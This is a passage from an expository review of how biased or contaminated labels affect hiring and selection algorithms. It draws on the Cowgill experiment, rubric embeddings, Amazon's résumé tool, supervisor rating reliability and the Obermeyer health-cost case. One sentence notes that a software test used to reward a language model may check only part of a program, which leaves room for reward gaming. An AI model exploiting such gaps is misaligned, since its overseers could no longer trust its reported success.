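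Attempts to clean up the labels face a similar problem. Cowgill cites research suggesting that experts are more consistent than other people but also more biased toward their own specialties. If so, their decisions may be better than a novice's and yet worse as training data. Averaging over more judges also has limits. Arbuzov (2026) calculates in *Decision System Engineering* that if the personal biases of twelve evaluators correlate .9, averaging their scores reduces those biases only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. Averaging cuts the random error to 29% of one evaluator's but doesn't reduce a bias that all twelve share.

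In Cowgill's setting, averaging can even do harm. Suppose seven screeners each independently pick the better type 45% of the time, and the firm follows the majority. The panel then picks the better type only 39% of the time, below the 40% threshold. An algorithm trained on the panel's picks would copy the bias that one trained on a single screener's picks would have corrected.

### A field experiment with software engineers

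*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) followed the model with an experiment at a large company that hires software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand past applications, using the words on each résumé along with education, work history and listed skills. Applications that led to an offer counted as successes. All others counted as failures, including those that recruiters had rejected on the résumé, so this was the "interviewed and passed" label.

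The algorithm scored about 40,000 new applications and flagged about 800 that it gave at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random draw guaranteed half of the flagged applicants an interview. The other half went through the usual review by recruiters, who didn't know about the algorithm. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

Recruiters would have interviewed about half of the flagged applicants anyway. The guarantee raised the share by 30 percentage points, and the remaining 20% or so had withdrawn. Cowgill could therefore isolate the people whom the algorithm wanted and the recruiters didn't. He divided the difference in offers between the two halves by the difference in interviews:

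$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{\text{offer rate with guarantee} - \text{offer rate without}}{\text{interview rate with guarantee} - \text{interview rate without}}.$$

Of the applicants whom the algorithm chose but recruiters rejected, 37% passed the interview and received an offer. With 400 people in each half, there would be about 120 extra interviews and 44 extra offers. These applicants were 14% more likely to pass than those both chose, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Recruiters had most often rejected them for a lack of qualifications. The gains came from people with unusual backgrounds, such as graduates of less selective colleges and applicants without a referral or previous experience.

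When recruiters knew which applicants the algorithm had chosen, they approved 85% of those who hadn't withdrawn, compared with 60% when they didn't know. Their own ratings of these applicants helped predict who would pass, but added nothing once Cowgill accounted for the algorithm's score.

For many features, the algorithm's weight and its effect on people with that feature had opposite signs, so the weights were a poor guide to whom it helped. An algorithm can subtract points for inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants if recruiters were subtracting even more. Someone who audits such a system by reading its weights could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

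An offer, however, is also a judgment. The algorithm found people the company's interviewers would like, which is what the company trained it to do. If the interviewers had shared the recruiters' bias, the label would have contained it too. Cowgill covers this case by letting evaluators discount the better type's successes. With pass rates of .6 and .4 and a $q$ of .45, a discount of about 19% is enough to make the algorithm prefer the wrong type. If the discount exceeds a third, no amount of noise in the screener's choices can make the algorithm prefer the better type.

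Besides the interviewers' opinions, the experiment includes one other check, the number of lines of code that employees added and deleted each day. By that measure, the hires whom only the algorithm had selected were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Lines of code are a crude measure, although the company reviewed each contribution and didn't pay people by the line.

The experiment is good evidence that a model trained on a mixed label can choose better than recruiters, at least for one job at one company, but weaker evidence that noise was the reason. Cowgill reports that the largest gains came from applicants whom recruiters rarely chose but judged inconsistently, as his theory predicts. But in the 2020 draft, the section on the role of noise is blank and several tables are missing, and Cowgill (2023) still lists the study as a working paper in his CV.

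### When the features reveal the group

A firm with only judgment labels can't rely on noise to correct them, but it can choose which features the model sees. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied that choice in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, using 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and most scores fell between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as the truth and then added a known bias, raising men's scores by $b$ points on average and lowering women's by the same amount, with $b$ between 0 and 2.5.

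The researchers first trained models on *text embeddings*, long lists of numbers that a language model computes from a document so that similar documents get similar numbers. They did not include gender as a feature. To measure bias, they changed names, pronouns and other cues to make a male and a female version of each application, then compared the predicted scores.

The inherited bias follows from a short argument. Suppose the added bias depends only on gender. The best prediction of a biased score is then

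$$\nu(x) = \mu(x) - b + 2b\,\pi(x),$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the best prediction of the true score from the features $x$ and $\pi(x)$ is the probability, given those features, that the applicant is a man. Comparing the male and female versions of the applications gives

$$\text{bias of the model} = \text{bias without the added error} + 2b\,\Delta\pi,$$

where $\Delta\pi$ is the average change in $\pi$ when an application switches from female to male cues. If the features reveal nothing about gender, $\Delta\pi$ is zero and none of the added bias gets through. The model then treats it as random error. If they reveal gender perfectly, all of it does.

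For the text embeddings, the estimate of $\Delta\pi$ was 0.91, so the models' predictions should reproduce about 91% of the added gap between men and women. At the largest bias, a gap of 5 points, that is about 4.6 points. When the researchers admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predictions at this level of bias, the admitted class had almost no women, and its average true score had fallen.

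A model could often still recover gender after the researchers replaced names, pronouns and similar cues with neutral ones. They measured this by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random man as more likely to be male than a random woman. Guessing gives 50%. The AUC was 99.6% for embeddings of the original documents and 81.3% for embeddings of the neutral versions. A model trained on the neutral versions automatically passes the test of swapping names and pronouns, because its input doesn't include them, but it can still penalize women through subtler patterns in the text.

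Isley and colleagues propose starting instead with a list of what ought to count. They worked with the admissions staff to define 396 *rubric features*, such as grades in particular courses, years of work in each sector and the strength of each recommendation. A language model read the applications and filled in the values. A model could recover gender from these features with an AUC of only 61.7%. Models trained on these features showed almost no bias when the researchers swapped the gender cues, and they admitted the classes with the most women and the highest true scores at every level of added bias.

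The models trained on embeddings predicted the biased scores more accurately than the models trained on the rubric, but they predicted the original scores less accurately. An engineer who could see only the biased scores would have preferred the embeddings, so Cowgill's warning about fit applies here too.

Two other remedies did worse. One removes everything correlated with gender from the embeddings, which pushes the admitted class toward the proportions of the applicant pool even if one group is better qualified. The other averages each applicant's predictions over the male and female versions. Before the researchers altered any scores, the embedding models already had a slight bias against men, of about 0.6 points. Averaging removed this advantage for women, although they had apparently earned it through qualifications that the embeddings captured poorly.

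### What a rubric lets through

A rubric blocks bias that works through features outside its list, but not bias in favor of something on the list. Isley and colleagues tested this by rewarding applicants who had majored in business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and penalizing everyone else. The rubric models learned to overvalue those majors, though they still showed almost no bias in the test with swapped cues and admitted more women than the embedding models did. As the reward grew, the true scores of the classes the rubric models admitted fell, eventually below those of the embedding models' classes.

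In a firm, the equivalent would be recruiters who overrate a famous employer on a résumé. Any sensible list of features would include previous employers, so the model would learn to give famous ones the same excessive weight, beyond what they deserve. The model's validity would fall, just as it does when a judge's $G$ is low.

The test also favored the rubric somewhat. The researchers built the rubric from the written guide that the officers had used to score applicants, so we would expect its features to predict the officers' scores well. A separate check on students who enrolled in 2024 avoids part of this problem by replacing the officers' scores with first-year grades in quantitative courses. After the researchers added bias to these grades, the rubric models again chose students with higher true grades than the embedding models did, though this check covers only admitted students.

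The artificial bias was also simpler than most real biases because it depended only on gender. Isley and colleagues expect similar results wherever experts can state their criteria clearly, including in hiring and in training language models, but their evidence comes from one master's program.

### Amazon's abandoned résumé tool

Amazon built the best-known biased hiring model but never fully adopted it. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that a team had been building programs since 2014 to review résumés and rate applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realized that the tool did not treat men and women alike for technical jobs. Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) reported that the models had learned from résumés submitted over ten years, mostly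 by men. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" and applicants from certain women's colleges.

The usual explanation is that the tool copied bias in managers' past hiring decisions, as the marketing professor Morewedge says in Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* The article notes that women made up 39% of Amazon's workforce in 2015, but that figure can't show whether managers were biased unless we also know who applied and how qualified they were.

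A shortage of women among past applicants does not produce such a penalty by itself either. Suppose 900 men and 100 women applied, and the company hired 10% of each. Penalizing the word "women's" would then not help a model predict who got hired. The result would be different if the tool looked for résumés that resembled those of current engineers. Goodman argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that such a tool is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce. Few engineers' résumés would mention a women's college, so the tool would count such a mention against an applicant even if every past decision had been fair.

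Isley and colleagues offer another explanation, that the data may have lacked features relevant to the job. Suppose the company hired everyone with a certain skill, and 20% of male applicants and 10% of female applicants had it. If the résumé data don't record the skill, the model will use whatever reveals gender as a substitute. It will estimate a 20% chance of being hired for men and 10% for women, even though the recruiters applied the same rule to everyone. A woman who has the skill will therefore score far too low.

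Their own study contains an example of this, with the sexes reversed. The embedding models were already slightly biased against men before the researchers added any bias to the labels. After the researchers adjusted for the rubric features, the officers' scores were 0.17 points higher for men than for women, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.41).

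Amazon has not published its data or the label it trained on, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and several could be true at once. Arab News (2018), which carried the Reuters report, reported that the tool was returning results almost at random when Amazon shut it down. That fits a model with poor features at least as well as one that had accurately learned the preferences of Amazon's recruiters.

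The explanations require different fixes. If the data lacked a relevant skill, recording that skill would probably have shrunk the penalty on the word "women's". If past recruiters had held women to a higher standard, the penalty would have remained even after Amazon recorded every relevant skill, and Amazon would have needed either different labels or features that revealed less about gender.

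## Supervisor ratings and work records as measures of success

A firm that distrusts its recruiters' decisions could train its model on how well the people it hired did the job. Findings from selection research seem to support this. In Goldberg's study, a regression trained on diagnoses did much better than the psychologists, and life-history questionnaires predict better when researchers base the scoring on outcomes than when experts decide it. But the outcome measure in most selection research is one supervisor's opinion. Supervisors' ratings are the most widely used criterion in industrial personnel research, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991).

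This research therefore needs to be cited carefully as support for outcome labels. When the criterion is a rating, a study that finds "outcomes" better than an expert's judgment has found a later judgment better than an earlier one. Even the diagnoses in Goldberg's study were judgments. A study that uses ratings as its criterion can't show whether sales figures or length of stay would make a better label than a supervisor's rating.

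### How far supervisors agree

*Interrater reliability* is the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same employees. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt pooled 40 samples with 14,650 people in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996) and found an average of .52 for overall job performance. If ratings follow a bell curve, as is usually assumed, two supervisors would agree about 67% of the time on which of two randomly chosen employees was better.

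Supervisors agree with themselves much better than with each other. When the same supervisor rated the same employees twice, the average correlation was .81. So most of the disagreement between supervisors comes from fairly stable differences in how they see an employee, rather than from passing moods.

Unreliable ratings make every predictor look worse than it is. Suppose a rating is the sum of true performance and an error that is unrelated to both performance and the predictor. The error increases the spread of the ratings but adds nothing to their covariance with the predictor. If $r_{yy}$ is the reliability, meaning the share of variance in the ratings that comes from true performance, then

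$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{yy}}.$$

When supervisor ratings have a reliability of .52, a predictor with a true validity of .50 will have an observed validity of only .36. Researchers often use the *correction for attenuation* to estimate the true validity, dividing the observed validity by $\sqrt{r_{yy}}$, the square root of the ratings' reliability. They could also correct for errors in the predictor, but the National Research Council advises against this when the aim is to judge how useful a test is, because employers have to choose people using test scores that contain those errors.

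More raters would help. Averaging $k$ ratings leaves true performance in place and divides the error variance by $k$, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_{yy}}{1+(k-1)\,r_{yy}}.$$

| Supervisors rating each employee | Reliability of the average rating | Observed validity when the true validity is .50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .52 | .36 |
| 2 | .68 | .41 |
| 4 | .81 | .45 |

The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If supervisors share a bias, their agreement about it will count as reliability.

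Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, points out that with enough data, random error in the ratings does no harm to the choice of people. It shrinks all the weights by the same proportion, so the formula still picks the same applicants. But the firm needs a larger sample to make up for the error. For weak predictors, a label with a reliability of .52 requires about twice as many employees as a perfectly reliable one. By the same reasoning, getting a second supervisor to rate each of the firm's 50 hires would help about as much as adding 16 hires with one rating each. The second ratings would cost far less, provided that another supervisor knows each employee's work.

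### The dispute over .52

For years researchers corrected validities using .52 as the standard interrater reliability of supervisor ratings, although more than two-thirds of the people in the underlying data came from one study of supervisors at 79 companies. European studies gave the same average. But *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), which covers 132 samples and limits the influence of the largest ones, puts the average at .65. It advises against using any single average because reliability differed so much between managers (.57) and other employees (.68).

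Supervisor ratings also tend to be more reliable when they are given for research than for administrative purposes, such as pay and promotion. Across 224 samples, the average reliability for overall performance was .61 for research ratings and .45 for administrative ratings. A firm's files usually contain administrative ratings. A supervisor who knows that a rating will affect somebody's pay may care more about motivating the employee or avoiding an argument than about being accurate. Gottfredson cites Bartlett's finding that scores on the same measure, given once for research and once for appraisal, were sometimes uncorrelated.

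Published validities depend on the reliability that researchers assume for the ratings. From the same data, an observed validity of .30 becomes .42 if the assumed reliability is .52, .37 if it is .65, and .34 if it is .80, a figure some researchers have proposed. The .80 figure comes from occupations where two raters typically watched the same person at the same time and in the same setting, so it is probably too high for ordinary supervisors.

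### What else is in a rating

Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, tried to measure how much of a rating reflects the employee and how much reflects the rater. They studied two sets of managers, one of 2,350 and one of 2,142. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also rated themselves. The raters' individual tendencies accounted for 62% of the variance in ratings in the first set and 53% in the second. The managers' performance accounted for 21% and 25%, and random error for 11% and 18%. These shares aren't directly comparable with a reliability of .52, which describes supervisors' ratings of overall performance.

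Like recruiters' strictness, these tendencies act as random error if the firm has many supervisors and hires are assigned to them at random. But if one supervisor rates all 50 hires, the model will learn her preferences along with whatever she has correctly observed. The firm would then have another model of one person's judgment, though the supervisor is better informed than the recruiter.

Some researchers object that not all differences between raters are error. One supervisor may see an employee deal with clients while another sees the same employee plan deliveries, and the employee may really be better at one than the other. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* makes this argument about ratings by bosses, peers and subordinates, and describes their views as alternative and perhaps equally valid.

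Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, estimated how much the reliability of ratings could change if some differences between raters reflect real performance rather than error. In two British samples of managers, differences related to the raters explained more than 49% of the variance in supervisors' ratings. Ordinary ratings don't record which situations each supervisor saw, so the researchers borrowed an estimate from assessment centers, where trained assessors watch candidates perform several different exercises. Roughly 34% to 38% of the variance in those assessors' ratings reflected differences in candidates' performance between exercises. In the first British sample, the reliability of overall scores was .50 if all rater differences counted as error. Counting a third of those differences as real information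 about performance would raise it to about .66.

If this is right, corrections based on .52 exaggerate how well selection methods work. The firm would also have a second reason to collect ratings from several supervisors, because together they would cover more of the job. But the assessment-center figure is a rough guide to ordinary offices, where supervisors have less training and nobody controls what they see.

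Supervisors' feelings about people also affect ratings. Lefkowitz and Battista (1995), in *Potential Sources of Criterion Bias in Supervisor Ratings Used for Test Validation*, followed new employees whose ratings would be used to validate an employment test. How much a supervisor liked an employee was very strongly associated with the rating, even after the researchers accounted for the employee's ability. After one month, ratings were also related to how qualified the supervisor had expected the employee to be. By five months that relationship had disappeared, but supervisors were giving higher ratings to employees of their own ethnic group, which they had not done at first. The study found no sign of bias by sex.

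Waiting longer for a rating may therefore replace one error with another. When Lefkowitz and Battista controlled for all these influences, the estimated validity of the test fell substantially. Bias may have inflated the original estimate. But supervisors may like people partly because they work well, in which case controlling for liking removes some real performance from the ratings. There is good evidence that liking and ratings go together, but it doesn't show how much of that liking is due to good work.

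### Why sales and turnover are not automatically better

Work records are also imperfect measures of performance. A salesperson's figures, for example, depend on her territory as well as her work. Suppose sellers' own performance accounts for 40% of the variance in sales, and the wealth of their territories, which is unrelated to their ability, accounts for the other 60%. A predictor that correlates .50 with true performance will then correlate only .32 with sales. It would correlate .36 with a single supervisor's rating at a reliability of .52, so in this example sales are a slightly worse measure of performance than the rating.

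The record could still look extremely reliable. If everyone keeps the same territory, sales in one year will closely match sales in the next, because the territory's effect repeats. Checking whether the figures are consistent from year to year, or whether the accounts are accurate, would reveal nothing wrong.

This *opportunity bias* does more damage if territories are not assigned at random. If managers give the richest ones to graduates of a favorite university, a model trained on sales will learn to score that university's graduates higher. The sales figures then reflect the managers' preference, even though nobody rated the sellers. The firm could reduce the problem by comparing each seller's sales with what her territory normally brings in, or by moving people between territories.

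Campbell and Wiernik (2015), in *The Modeling and Assessment of Work Performance*, define performance as the things people do that contribute to the organization's goals, so they would not call such sales figures performance. In their view, sales and similar results can measure performance only if the individual controls nearly all of the variation in them. Even an employer that cares about revenue rather than performance in this sense needs to know, when ranking applicants, how much each would add in the same territory.

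Records also leave things out, which psychologists call *criterion deficiency*. Sales figures don't show whether a seller trained a new colleague or misled a customer. A software test used to reward a language model has the same weakness if it checks only part of what a program should do. We also can't assume that people who do well on the recorded parts of a job do well on the missing ones. Carpenter and Berry found in 2017 that how well people did their core tasks correlated only .06 with counterproductive behavior, which includes theft, bullying and unexcused absence.

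What a measure of success leaves out can change which predictors an employer thinks are worth having. In a large US Army study, cognitive tests were the best predictors of technical skill, and questionnaires about personality and interests added little to them. But the questionnaires improved predictions of effort, leadership, discipline and fitness, and in some cases were the best predictors. If the Army had recorded only technical skill, it might have dropped the questionnaires.

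Turnover records are particularly ambiguous. An analyst who leaves for a better job after a year has the same length of stay as one whose manager forced her out after a year. A model trained to predict long stays may therefore give low scores to people with good prospects elsewhere.

Both ratings and records can also mislead because they depend on when performance is measured. Campbell and Wiernik explain that people improve at different rates and jobs change, so the best performers in the first six months may not be the best three years later. A firm that trains a model on new hires' first-quarter sales may end up selecting people who learn fast or who already know the product.

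Supervisor ratings and work records measure partly different things. In 1995 Bommer and colleagues pooled 50 samples that had both supervisors' ratings and more objective measures, such as output or sales. After correction for measurement error, the average correlation was .39, so the two kinds of measure shared only about 15% of their variance. They agreed better when both covered the same aspect of the work. A firm that switches from ratings to sales is therefore likely to change what it selects for, rather than just get a cleaner version of the same label.

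### The military's attempt at a better criterion

Thorndike sorted measures of success into three groups by how close they come to an employer's full goal. An *immediate* criterion, such as a grade at the end of training, is available early. An *intermediate* criterion, such as a supervisor's rating after a year, comes later and reflects more of the job. The *ultimate* criterion is the full goal, which for a soldier would include conduct in a war that may never happen.

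Nobody can observe the ultimate criterion, so there is no final standard for checking other measures. Gottfredson considers this the main reason the problem is so hard. A researcher can test a predictor by correlating it with a criterion, but to defend the criterion she has to argue from the content of the job and from how several imperfect measures relate to one another.

In the 1980s the US armed forces made an expensive attempt to measure job performance more directly. All four services developed hands-on tests, in which examiners watched people carry out tasks from their own jobs. The Army's part was especially large. Campbell and Wiernik report that its researchers developed more than 100 indicators of performance for each job they studied, and collected data on two groups of 10,000 soldiers at three points in their service. Hands-on tests need equipment and extra staff, and they take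 examinees and their supervisors away from work.

The Marine Corps test for riflemen shows how much even this kind of measure depends on judgment. Experts gave 60% of the weight to basic tasks such as land navigation and first aid, 25% to live-fire shooting, and 15% to advanced versions of two of the basic tasks. The aptitude test that the Marines used to assign recruits to infantry jobs correlated .51 with land navigation but only .13 with live fire. If the experts had given more weight to shooting and less to navigation, the same aptitude test would have looked less valid for the same marines.

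Scores from watching people work were not always reliable either. When marines repeated the tasks, the correlation between their first and second scores ranged from .73 for land navigation to .17 for one of the exercises with an automatic weapon, with live fire at .45. The total over many tasks is more reliable than the score on any one of them, and for Navy machinist's mates in the engine room the National Research Council gives a reliability of .72.

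Supervisors' ratings correlated only weakly with these hands-on tests, from .18 to .28 across nine Army jobs. Written tests of job knowledge correlated more strongly with them in all nine jobs, from .35 to .57. If we take .25 as typical for the ratings and assume reliabilities of .52 for the ratings and .72 for the hands-on tests, the correlation corrected for unreliability is about .41. That is close to the average that Bommer and colleagues found for civilian jobs.

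The ratings may still have been informative, because supervisors also see what people normally do, while a hands-on test shows what they can do when an examiner is watching. Campbell and Wiernik cite a meta-analysis in which these two kinds of performance, called typical and maximum, correlated .42 after correction. The ratings may also have reflected effort, leadership and discipline, which the hands-on tests did not measure.

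The most useful result for the military was probably that its general aptitude score predicted hands-on job performance, not only classroom grades. The correlation was positive in all 23 jobs that the services studied, with a median of .26, or .38 after adjustment for the narrower range of scores among people they had already accepted. In all 13 Army and Marine jobs that had both written knowledge tests and hands-on tests, the more specialized aptitude scores predicted the written results better. Some of that advantage may come from errors that the written aptitude and knowledge tests share, which the next section discusses.

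Among 7,093 service members, performance on the tests improved with experience in every aptitude group, though those with the highest aptitude scores performed slightly better in their first year than those with the lowest did after more than three years. A model trained on such test results needs data on how long each person had been in the job, or it will treat the effects of experience as differences in talent.

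### When health-care costs stood in for health

The best-known case of a well-recorded but badly chosen outcome comes from medicine. American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan examined one that affected millions of patients. It predicted what each patient's care would cost, and its users treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high need.

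Cost is a convenient label because it is already in the records and doesn't require a doctor to judge how sick anyone is. But it depends on how much care people receive as well as how much they need. Because access to care is unequal, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score and had more signs of uncontrolled illness.

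The algorithm did its assigned task, predicting costs, reasonably well. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study of the same problem, notes that the models predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. An engineer who checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions, even separately for each group, would have found nothing wrong. The researchers found the error by comparing the scores with the patients' health.

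Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the problem by simulating a correction. They replaced healthier White patients above the score that qualified people for help with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of those receiving help who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures describe the disparity in the existing system, and the researchers did not train a new model to get them.

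They also trained new models on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the label produced this improvement, but the number of chronic conditions is an imperfect label too. Conditions appear in the records only after a diagnosis, so patients who rarely see a doctor may still look healthier than they are.

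## How a measure of success becomes contaminated

Health-care costs were a poor label for health partly because they also reflected access to care. Psychologists have called this kind of fault criterion bias since 1950, when Brogden and Taylor published *The theory and classification of criterion bias*. Brogden and Taylor complained that their colleagues insisted on validating all tests but rarely thought systematically about the criteria they validated them against.

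SIOP's teaching text still lists their four kinds of bias. One is criterion deficiency, which the last section described. *Criterion contamination* means that the measure includes something that doesn't belong, such as access to care. *Scale unit bias* means that equal steps on the measure don't stand for equal steps in performance. On a five-point rating, going from 4 to 5 may take far more improvement than going from 2 to 3, but both steps count the same in a correlation. *Criterion distortion* means that the parts of a measure are combined with the wrong weights, as when a call center counts speed twice as heavily as solved problems although it values both equally.

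Contamination in a measure of success can make a predictor look good even if the predictor has nothing to do with performance. This happens when the predictor shares the contamination, which raises its correlation with the measure, and the firm may mistake the increase for validity. Contamination that is unrelated to the predictor acts as extra noise and lowers the correlation a little.

### A worked example

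Suppose the firm gives applicants a reasoning test, and supervisors later rate their work. (Ignore for now the fact that only hired people get ratings.) Let $X$ be the test score and $T$ true performance, each with a standard deviation of 1, and let them correlate $\rho = .20$. The rating is

$$R = T + cX + e,$$

where $e$ is random error with a variance of 1 and $c$ is the amount of the test score that leaks into the rating. The correlation between test and rating is then

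$$r = \frac{\rho + c}{\sqrt{2 + c^2 + 2c\rho}}.$$

With no leak, the correlation is .14. Suppose $c$ is .5, so that an employee who scored one standard deviation above average on the test gets an extra half point from her supervisor. The correlation becomes $.70/\sqrt{2.45}$, or .45. The table compares this with a leak of the same size from something irrelevant, such as height, assuming height is unrelated to both the test and performance.

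| | Clean rating | Height leaks in | Test score leaks in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between test and rating | .14 | .13 | .45 |
| Agreement between two supervisors with the same bias | .50 | .56 | .59 |
| Validity of the test after correction for unreliability | .20 | .18 | .58 |
| Correlation between rating and true performance | .71 | .67 | .70 |

A shared bias raises agreement between supervisors, as both contaminated columns show. A firm that checked its ratings by asking a second supervisor would conclude that the contaminated ratings were better than the clean ones. The usual correction for unreliability makes things worse, because it treats whatever two supervisors agree on as true performance, and here part of their agreement comes from the test score. The corrected validity is .58, almost three times the true figure. Collecting more ratings doesn't help either. With four supervisors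 per employee, the observed correlation between the test and the average rating is .54.

The bottom row shows that ratings containing the test score measure true performance almost as well as clean ratings do. They might therefore work well for deciding who needs more training, but they can't be used to judge the test.

Contaminated ratings also distort comparisons with other predictors. Suppose the firm has a work sample, a short trial of the job's tasks, which correlates .30 with true performance and is unrelated to the test. With clean ratings, the observed validities are .21 for the work sample and .14 for the test. With contaminated ratings, they are .19 and .45, so the test looks more than twice as good as the work sample even though it is the weaker predictor. The National Research Council, citing the psychologist Lee Cronbach, regards this as a particular concern because the same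 fault raises one predictor's observed validity and lowers another's.

A model trained on the contaminated ratings would make the same mistake. Even with unlimited data, it would weight the test .70 and the work sample .30. Its validity for true performance would be about .30, the same as that of the work sample alone, while the correct weights would give .36.

### How a predictor gets into the criterion

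The simplest form of contamination occurs when a supervisor knows an employee's test score before rating them. SIOP gives the example of a supervisor who rates someone's decision making after learning that the person did very well on a test of critical reasoning. The score's influence on ratings may fade as the supervisor sees more of the employee's work, as the influence of early expectations did in Lefkowitz and Battista's study.

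A supervisor who helped to choose an employee has a further reason to rate her highly, since a low rating would reflect badly on the choice. In a 1988 study of a large public sector organization, Schoorman found that supervisors gave higher ratings to employees whose hiring they had supported than to employees they had played no part in hiring. They gave somewhat lower ratings to people hired against their advice. But Schoorman had no independent measure of the work, so the employees whom supervisors had supported may in fact have been better.

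*Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Angelovski, Brandts and Solà, 2015) compared managers' scores with those of outside experts in a laboratory experiment. Each manager had three employees: one the manager had recommended for hiring, one the manager had passed over but got anyway, and one who had been there from the start. The employees all read the same two-page business case and answered two questions about it, and the managers and three outside experts scored the answers. In all four versions of the experiment, managers were more favorable than the experts to the person they had picked, or harsher than the experts to the person they had passed over. Giving managers a financial incentive, or having them do the task themselves first, made them less generous to both employees but did not remove the bias.

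The employees also rated one another. In three of the four versions, the employee who had been there from the start showed the same bias as the manager, even though that employee had no part in the choice. A firm that averaged the manager's ratings with a co-worker's would therefore have kept much of the error, and the agreement between the two would have made the ratings seem more trustworthy than they were.

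If a supervisor chose everyone she rates and favors them all equally, her bias raises every rating by the same amount and does not change correlations with the ratings. The bias distorts those correlations when other people chose some of the employees, or when she is most generous to those who impressed her most at the interview. In the second case, her interview scores would look more valid than they are.

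Contamination can also occur when the ratings are accurate. If managers see the test scores and give high scorers the richest sales territories, opportunity bias will produce part of the correlation between scores and sales. If managers instead give high scorers better mentors, those employees may become better at the job. The test then predicts true performance, but much of its validity would disappear if managers stopped acting on the scores.

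Supervisors' ratings can be contaminated even if supervisors never see the interview scores, because they and the interviewers may have the same picture of a good employee. If both believe that good analysts speak confidently, confident speakers will get high interview scores and high ratings regardless of the quality of their analysis. An AI grader that favors the writing of certain AI models could cause a similar problem if developers used it both to select a model and to evaluate the result.

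Two tests can both reward an irrelevant skill in the same way. The National Research Council notes that military training grades may depend more on verbal ability than the job does. A recruit who reads quickly has an advantage on both a written aptitude test and a written test of job knowledge. This may partly explain why the military's aptitude scores predicted scores on written tests better than scores on hands-on tests. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because aptitude really is related to job knowledge and some of the hands-on scores were unreliable.

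Finally, the criterion may be a later decision by the same organization, such as a promotion or a raise. Promotion records are easy to collect and look like outcomes. But if a firm tends to promote people who resemble its current managers, any predictor that detects the resemblance will appear valid, even if those people manage no better than others.

### Do assessment centers predict performance or promotion?

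The best-known dispute over this kind of contamination concerns assessment centers, the sets of observed exercises mentioned in the last section. Over a day or more, candidates for management jobs might lead a discussion, act out a difficult meeting with a subordinate and work through a pile of letters and memos. The assessors then combine their judgments, usually into one overall rating. AT&T brought the method into industry in 1956, and by 1987 more than 2,000 organizations were thought to use it.

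In 1977 Klimoski and Strickland noted that assessment centers seemed better at predicting who would get ahead in a company than who would do the job well. A review that Cohen and colleagues published the same year found median correlations of .63 with ratings of potential, .40 with career progress and .33 with job performance. Assessors are often managers from the same firm, so they have a good sense of what it values and whom it tends to promote. They may simply be predicting whom managers like themselves will promote. If so, a center could have a high validity coefficient even in a firm that regularly promoted the wrong people.

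When Klimoski and Brickner returned to the question in 1987, there was another reason for doubt. Assessors are supposed to rate separate skills, such as leadership and judgment. But studies kept finding that ratings of different skills in the same exercise were correlated, while ratings of the same skill in different exercises were only weakly correlated. If assessors weren't measuring the skills, it was unclear why their ratings predicted anything. Researchers still disagree about what the ratings measure, as the title of *Assessment centers do not measure competencies* (2024) suggests.

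However, the failure to measure separate skills doesn't by itself show that the validity is spurious. *2 Field-Tests of an Explanation of Assessment-Center Validity* (Russell and Domm, 1995) describes another explanation from Klimoski and Brickner's article, which is that the ratings predict how well someone will carry out the tasks and roles of the job. A person who runs a simulated meeting well may also run real meetings well, even if nobody can say which skill is responsible.

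*Meta-Analysis of Assessment Center Validity* (Gaugler, Rosenthal and colleagues, 1987) tests the contamination argument in the most detail, combining 107 validity coefficients from 47 studies. The table gives the average coefficients, grouped first by what the researchers measured afterwards and then by why the organization ran the center. The corrected figures adjust for unreliable measures of success and for the narrower range of people studied.

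| | Coefficients | Observed validity | Corrected validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion: ratings of potential | 13 | .40 | .53 |
| Criterion: ratings of job performance | 44 | .25 | .36 |
| Criterion: career advancement | 33 | .30 | .36 |
| Purpose: promotion | 52 | .24 | .30 |
| Purpose: selection | 24 | .29 | .41 |
| Purpose: finding management talent early | 15 | .30 | .46 |
| Purpose: research only | 6 | .42 | .48 |

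Klimoski and Strickland's argument predicts the difference between potential and performance. A rating of someone's potential is an opinion about how far she will go in the company, and much of what assessors provide is the same kind of opinion.

Career advancement should be a better test, since it consists largely of actual decisions about promotion and pay. After correction, the centers predicted it no better than they predicted job performance, but that result depends on how the corrections were made. Gaugler and colleagues assumed an average reliability of .61 for ratings. They had no data on the reliability of career records, so they cautiously treated them as perfectly reliable. If luck plays a part in promotions, the true figure for career advancement is higher than the corrected figure of .36.

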